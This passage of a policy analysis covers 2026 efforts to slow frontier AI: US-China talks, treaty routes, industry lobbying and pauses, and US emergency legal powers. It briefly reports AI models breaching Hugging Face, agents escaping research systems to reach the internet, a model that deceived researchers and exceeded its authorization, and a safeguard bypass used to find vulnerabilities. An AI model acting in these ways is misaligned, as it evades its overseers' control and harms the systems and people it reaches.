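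Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI and would not delay the training of a new model.

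The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", which was new for him. He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). KJZZ linked the timing to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director.

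The day before he announced the guardrails, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He may see no contradiction, since an arrangement between two presidents gives no power to an international body. If so, a bilateral deal is the only kind of international slowdown with much chance while he is in office. Its terms could still be very weak, because a shared testing checklist would count as a guardrail just as a cap on training would. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

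### What Chinese officials have said

Xi has talked more about keeping AI under human control than about how fast it is developed. In the summer he said AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He repeated the point about human control to Trump in Washington in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and again in Shenzhen, according to China's state news agency. At the Asia-Pacific summit that week, he urged countries to deepen cooperation on AI.

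These statements do not rule out a slowdown, but they do not offer one either. A government could require human control and build emergency systems while its companies trained larger models as fast as they could. Trump claimed on September 24 that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but that is his account of Xi's position. An American proposal with specific limits would better test what Xi would accept, and Trump has not announced one.

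### Incident alerts and limits on development

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but it still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, describes the remaining steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. One government would likely notify the other if an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into computer systems in the other country.

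Through a working channel, a government would learn that something had gone wrong, probably after the fact. A limit on development, by contrast, would have to stop companies from doing what they want to do. The two governments would need to agree on what to limit, such as computation used in training, and on how to check each other's compliance, and each would need legal power over its own developers. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an inspector outside the building can't tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

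The Cold War suggests that rivals can agree on ways to communicate long before they agree to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 but did not cap their missile launchers until 1972. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of the hotline agreement, though it had taken years to negotiate. The closest AI equivalent of the test ban might be a limit on one dangerous kind of training rather than a general halt.

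Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the talks will go much further soon. He thinks September's results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. He still thinks the dialogue is useful for building confidence and helping each side understand the risks.

### The United Nations

The Security Council heard from the AI executives on September 23, but the briefing doesn't bind any country. The council can pass binding resolutions, which need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, China and Russia are permanent members, so Trump alone could block a resolution for a global halt.

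No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind member states. In 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can restrict development. In November, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Willing countries could agree on rules without the United States, but they could not directly slow American companies' work there.

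### What a president can sign alone

A president can make an international promise much more easily than he can make American companies keep it.

| Instrument | Who has to approve it | Whether it could halt training in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment with no legal force | The president | Only if companies comply voluntarily |
| Executive agreement made on the president's own authority | The president, who must report it to Congress | Only if the president already has legal power to order a halt |
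| Agreement that Congress approves by ordinary law | Both chambers, with 60 senators to end debate, and the president | Yes, if the law includes a halt |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes, though penalties would need a separate law |

Trump could therefore set up an incident channel or exchange testing methods without a vote in Congress. He could also sign a joint statement with Xi favoring slower development, but to enforce it he would need a statute, existing or new, that lets him restrict developers.

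If every Democratic senator voted for it, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes, the same number as a veto override. An override would require those Republicans to defy Trump, but they could vote for a treaty he had negotiated while still supporting him. Democrats would have reasons to hesitate, including distrust of a deal between Trump and Xi. The treaty also might not last, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

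### Whether China would overtake a slower United States

The argument that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States matters most to people in power. Trump uses it against both domestic and international rules, and members of Congress can use it to oppose an American pause without dismissing the dangers of AI. Its effect on the public is mixed. In the September polls, most people wanted to outpace China, but more people cared strongly about keeping AI under human control.

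The evidence for it is that the American lead is real but limited. McGuire says the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. How much a pause would cost depends on the size of the lead, the length of the pause and how fast China advances in the meantime:

remaining lead = *L* − *s* × *P*

Here *L* is the lead in months, *P* is the length of the pause in months, and *s* is China's speed during the pause as a fraction of its usual speed. With a hypothetical American lead of eight months, a six-month American pause would leave a lead of two months if China kept its usual speed, or five months if China slowed to half speed because it had fewer new American methods to copy. A 12-month pause would put China four months ahead if it kept its usual speed. The argument is therefore fairly weak against a short pause and much stronger against a permanent ban,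 since China would eventually erase any lead if it kept going.

China's speed depends partly on American chips, and the administration's conduct on chip sales has not matched its argument. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored sales, while Bessent was more hawkish. In November, Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He defends sales by saying that China would otherwise make its own chips.

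Advocates of a mutual slowdown answer that the argument applies only to stopping alone. Scher and colleagues propose a halt in which the two countries would monitor AI chips so that each could verify that the other had stopped. On this view, a more dangerous system would threaten both countries whichever one built it, so each gains if the other stops too. Khanna's proposal for inspections and safety standards rests on a similar idea but is less demanding.

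Reliable inspections could be enough for a deal if each government is racing only because it fears the other, but they would not help if either would rather keep going even when the other stopped. A freeze at present levels would also leave China in second place, which Xi might refuse, while a deal that let China catch up before both stopped would be very hard to win support for in Washington.

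## How AI companies lobby, spend and pause

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said frontier AI should advance more slowly. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to a campaign network that favors light regulation. The companies' political spending and actual pauses are better evidence of what they would accept than their leaders' statements are.

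### Election spending in 2026

The industry's main political group was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). Its best-known funders were Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group backed candidates in either party who wanted a single national approach to AI regulation, but planned ads about subjects such as immigration and the economy. According to the newspaper's *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

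Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Affiliates, including a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, may hold some of the rest.

Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred the group from using the company's first $20 million to influence federal elections. The gift could still help candidates indirectly, because a nonprofit of this kind generally has to keep electoral work below half of its spending.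 Each dollar it spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

Meta concentrated on the states, whose legislatures have passed the first frontier AI laws. By February it had announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project.

After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%), as did at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%). These rates are weak evidence of how much either group's spending affected the results, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races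 lost, according to a WIRED analysis described in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Individual races are more informative. The table draws on that article, NDTV Profit, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, and *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* from UA.News. It includes Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry.

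| Race | Spending by AI-related groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary, June | Leading the Future, $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First, $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House primary, March | Public First, more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a closely linked group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
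| Florida governor | Leading the Future, more than $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but came out in favor of state AI regulation |
| California House, Scott Wiener | Public First, $3 million to a committee supporting him | Wiener won |
| California House, Jimmy Gomez | Guardrails Alliance, more than $1 million against him | Gomez lost |

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, so his defeat looked like a warning to other legislators. But Public First spent almost twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did, so it is hard to attribute the result to money alone. The victory also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million.

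Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election. According to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The midterms were therefore a weak test of whether industry money could protect candidates from voters who disliked AI.

They didn't test support for a slowdown either, because Public First's candidates mostly promised oversight. Foushee, for example, called for rules on chatbots and federal transparency standards. Public First's most lasting achievement may be helping to elect Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and can now introduce similar bills in Congress.

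### Lobbying for preemption

Leading the Future's main legislative goal is a national framework that would replace differing state rules. In the June primaries it supported Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the House draft that would preempt state laws, praising "proven legislative champions", as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports. The network's Democratic arm also endorsed Sam Liccardo, who wants Congress to finish Obernolte's bill, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

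A company can favor preemption simply because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than 50. But preemption would also take the decision about a slowdown away from the states and leave it to Congress, where bills are easier to block. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic has supported state laws in California and New York. The disagreement matters most if Congress does nothing, because state laws would then be the only binding American rules specific to frontier AI.

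### What executives said about slowing down

In a June essay, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In July, after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

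Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the clearest appeal for a slowdown in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12. He argued that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

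Other executives responded within days. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept outside evaluators too, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

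Amodei and Altman specifically promised to let evaluators in. Evaluators may find a reason to stop, but their presence alone doesn't slow training. The second step would slow it, but companies may not be free to take it together. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint pause would keep better products off the market. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the pause Anthropic described in June. Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting a pause from antitrust law or by ordering one.

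### How long the companies' own pauses lasted

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favor the behavior that scores best.

| Measure | What stopped | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, announced August 18 | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Ended |
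| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run | That run only | Until August 28 | Ended |
| OpenAI's wider halt, from September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models | 11 days | Ended October 1 |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Permanent for that version | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |
| Anthropic's partial halts, described August 31 | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | No restart date found |

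The August measures followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. They were narrower than headlines about a training pause implied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. But many Astra workloads stayed on hold beyond the two weeks, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

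OpenAI halted more of its work in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the internet. The company says it fixed the flaws they exploited before it resumed training without internet access, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI decided when the work was safe to restart. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of its internal systems, but they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

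OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model also tried to deceive researchers in testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI had planned the release for October and released the replacement on November 17, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade.

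The safeguards that OpenAI kept may slow its research more than these pauses did. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the models it watches. On a fixed supply of chips, the useful share of that computation is

1 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.83

The company would therefore get about 17% less of this work done while the overhead stayed that high. By comparison, an 11-day halt is 3% of a year. But the overhead applies only to the models OpenAI monitors, and the company could buy more chips or make monitoring more efficient.

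### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was committed under its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a much broader commitment than any of these pauses. The version that took effect on February 24 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

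The company reasoned that it shouldn't stop alone while others went ahead. But when competition is intense, developers are least likely to have a significant lead and have the strongest incentive to cut corners. If several companies adopted the same condition and none was far ahead, none would have to pause.

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that sounded stronger. He said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus was more guarded. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from it that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus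 is probably the better guide to what Anthropic intends, because companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus.

Still, Anthropic stopped some of its work in August, six months after it dropped the pledge. A company may pause without having promised to, especially to fix a security problem that could harm its customers.

### What a pause would cost

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran. Its initial public offering (IPO) raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect rapid growth, which a long pause would threaten.

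Computing contracts add to the pressure against pausing. Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is 55% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. During a six-month pause, Anthropic would owe $18.6 billion, although it could use many of the chips to serve customers.

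Anthropic could afford six months of SpaceXAI payments. It had about $131 billion on hand before the IPO, by thezvi's account, and expected $79.4 billion more from the sale. The payments would take about 9% of the total. Outside shareholders would struggle to stop a pause, because the founders hold a special class of stock that lets them largely control the company. But thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which it would find hard to pay if its revenue stopped growing.

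The more immediate danger is losing customers to a competitor. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's debut and claimed it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI also has investors to satisfy, and in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after postponing its stock listing to 2027.

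A pause that applied to every developer would remove much of this danger. Companies could keep selling existing models and save some of the money they now spend on training new ones. Executives can therefore sincerely favor a shared slowdown and still refuse to stop alone.

### Whether industry support helps a government slowdown

The companies' records on legislation only partly match what their leaders said in 2026. SB 1047 is a useful test because it would have let California restrict the release of dangerous models.

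| Company | What its leader said about pace in 2026 | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 | Wider position on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The industry needs to pace the frontier | Opposed it | Mandatory rules, but only at the federal level |
| Anthropic | A delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Supports state laws as well as federal rules |
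| Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Opposed it | Funds committees for state elections |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | Musk supported it | Signed the voluntary White House accord |

Anthropic's record fits its statements best, though the state laws it supports do not limit training. OpenAI's call for national rules is harder to interpret, because it could mean a strong federal regulator or a modest disclosure law that preempts stricter state rules. None of the positions in the table amounts to support for a legally required training halt.

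Industry warnings can still help advocates of a slowdown. Trump has called the danger a "hoax", and legislators have less reason to believe him when the people building the models say it is real. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description in September. But he wanted companies to develop their own rules first and Congress to make some of them law later, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

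Other Republicans used the companies' statements as a reason not to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to. He said Congress could not impose a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. Two weeks later, six companies signed the voluntary accord, which sets no limit on training.

So far, industry support for a slowdown has mostly served as a substitute for one imposed by government. That could change, because the companies' main condition is that their competitors slow down too, and a government can ensure that more reliably than a voluntary agreement can. A leading developer would give stronger evidence of support by lobbying for the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend AI development even if the bill left stricter state laws in place.

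## Emergency powers that governments already hold

A government can stop a frontier model without a new law by using a power it already has, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30.

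### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

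The two sides, both interested parties, disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

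Commerce eased the order in stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. On June 30 it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and promised the government expanded early access to future models for testing.

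The government could move quickly because few officials had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the administration's voluntary testing process, according to S&P Global (2026).

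That threat may be enough to delay other releases. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown, a second developer initially limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Courts cannot easily review a request that a company chooses to accept.

### How using a model became an export

Export controls are usually public rules about which items need a license for which destinations. With an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had mostly used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

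The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian citizen read controlled source code in San Francisco counts as an export to India.

The main objection is that someone who uses a model does not receive its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's source code or weights (the parameters that training produces). In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told cloud companies that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to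 extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought Commerce lacked this power.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the model starts to resemble a transfer of technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By that analogy, the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make access a transfer of technology.

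The order was also much broader than one of its legal grounds. Commerce cited a regulation about exports that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order required a license for every foreign national, including citizens of US allies. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared.

Its other legal basis, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology, fits better. Rozenshtein says an order limited to the model's weights would have been easier to defend, but ordinary users could have kept using the model because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

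No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In a similar case in 2007, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed a company's appeal over arms-export licenses as moot because the State Department had decided to stop denying its applications. A short order can therefore end before judges decide whether it was legal, which leaves Commerce free to send another on the same legal theory.

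A longer order would face a court challenge, but on narrow grounds. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts usually use to strike down poorly reasoned agency actions, so a challenger would have to show that Commerce exceeded its legal power or violated the Constitution.

### Why the order did not stop training

An export control applies only when something passes to a foreign person or country. American employees can train a model in an American data center and use it to help build the next one without exporting anything. The June letter did not stop Anthropic from training new models or selling its older ones.

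The order could still have slowed Anthropic's research because it applied to foreign employees. Under a lasting control on a model's weights, researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents would need a license to work on that model. Rozenshtein warns that this might exclude the people needed to fix the safety problem. A company that depended heavily on such researchers would lose time, but the rest of its staff could keep training models.

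BIS can restrict training by foreign companies more directly because it controls chip exports. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American chips. The rule has no end date, so it could slow Chinese developers for years, but it does not slow American ones.

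WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, so it now appears to be claiming more authority. The same rule removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To restrict weights now, Commerce would need a new listing or another letter.

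### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most US economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An emergency lasts a year, but he can renew it indefinitely. Presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979.

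A president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop a company from selling model access to foreigners. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review notes. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers may qualify. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exception when he blocked Trump's attempt to ban downloads of TikTok.

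The act is poorly suited to stopping a domestic training run. If an American company trains a model on its own computers with its own staff, there may be no foreign transaction to block. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders, but Treasury normally treats a company as blocked only if sanctioned people own at least half of it. The government could also try to block foreign purchases that the training depends on, such as chips made in Taiwan, but that would do more to delay expansion than to stop a run already under way.

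### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to fill defense orders before others and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. These powers exist mainly to make companies produce things, and in practice the president delegates most of them to department heads.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's defense secretary, warned that he might invoke the act to compel the company to supply its services without those restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That would have used an emergency power to remove a developer's limits, the opposite of what supporters of a slowdown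 want.

The act could still slow training if the government diverted computing power to other work. For example, if a developer had to give half of its chips to defense work, a one-month training run would take two months.

The federal government went further in October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals for the war. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation. The board acted under wartime laws that later served as models for the Defense Production Act, so a president might argue that he can likewise shut down AI training to free chips or electricity for defense. But he would have to show that the military needed those resources, and the act doesn't clearly cover a shutdown ordered out of fear that a new model would be dangerous.

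President Joe Biden used another part of the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order gave the government information but did not stop any training runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress extends them. The 2018 renewal ran until September 2025, so using them after that depends on further extensions.

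### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, sometimes called an "internet kill switch", lets the president close radio stations in a declared national emergency. Franklin Roosevelt used it to take control of radio after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The president can close facilities for wire communication, which would include internet cables, only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. That power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

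With such a proclamation, a president could try to disconnect a data center from the internet. Customers would lose access to models running there, but a training run could continue on data already stored on site. A run spread across several sites would probably stop, because the sites have to exchange results constantly. To halt a run at a single site, the government would have to argue that the connections between its chips are a "facility" for wire communication. No court has decided whether the section covers those connections.

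### Supply-chain risk designations

Two US laws let the defense secretary exclude a supplier that could compromise the systems it sells from military contracts. Pete Hegseth used both against Anthropic in March 2026, after a dispute over surveillance and weapons. Neither exclusion has a fixed end date.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California struck down the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism.

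On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the government didn't have to show malice. The test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

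The surviving designation keeps Claude out of Defense Department work, including work that contractors do for the department. Anthropic can still train models and sell them to everyone else. Any effect on training would come through lost revenue.

Hegseth had tried to go much further on February 27, when he barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, a defense contractor, supplies Anthropic with computing power, so the ban could have stopped training by cutting off Anthropic's access to chips. Judge Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban. Unless a higher court reverses her ruling, it removes the only version of this power that could have halted training.

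### What the courts have said about emergency powers

The leading case on presidential emergency power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Just under eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

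No federal law clearly authorizes the president to halt domestic training because a model might be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would create that power, but Congress has neither passed nor rejected it, so a president who acted now would probably be in Jackson's uncertain middle category. If Congress voted the power down, the president's position would be closer to Truman's, because Congress had rejected in 1947 the kind of seizure power Truman later used.

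In February 2026, the Supreme Court also limited IEEPA, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. An order blocking foreign access to a model is easier to defend in court than a tariff because the act expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. But three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clear authorization from Congress before a president claims a power of such economic importance. They would probably expect the same for an industry-wide halt to training, on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

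Judges are more cautious when a company asks them to suspend a national security order immediately. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic while it considered the case, citing the "active military conflict" with Iran. The court's final decision came more than six months after Anthropic filed suit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An order could therefore delay a model for months even if a court eventually strikes it down.

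| US power | Trigger | Who decides | Could it halt a domestic training run? | How long it lasts | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | A national security risk from foreign access | Commerce Department | No, though it could exclude foreign staff | Until Commerce withdraws it | Limited to whether Commerce exceeded its power or violated the Constitution |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President | Probably not | One year, renewable indefinitely | Courts seldom question the emergency itself but do test whether the act covers the measure |
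| Defense Production Act | A national defense need for the resources | President or the officials he delegates to | Possibly, by diverting chips or electricity | While the need lasts and the act is in force | Whether the order fits the act, probably with deference on defense needs |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed state or threat of war, for wire facilities | President | Possibly, if the run depends on links between sites | Until six months after the war or threat ends, at most | Untested for data centers |
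| Supply-chain designation | A risk that someone could sabotage or manipulate a product | Defense secretary, for military contracts | No | Until the secretary withdraws it or a court strikes it down | Courts reached opposite results under two different laws |

### The European Union, Britain and China

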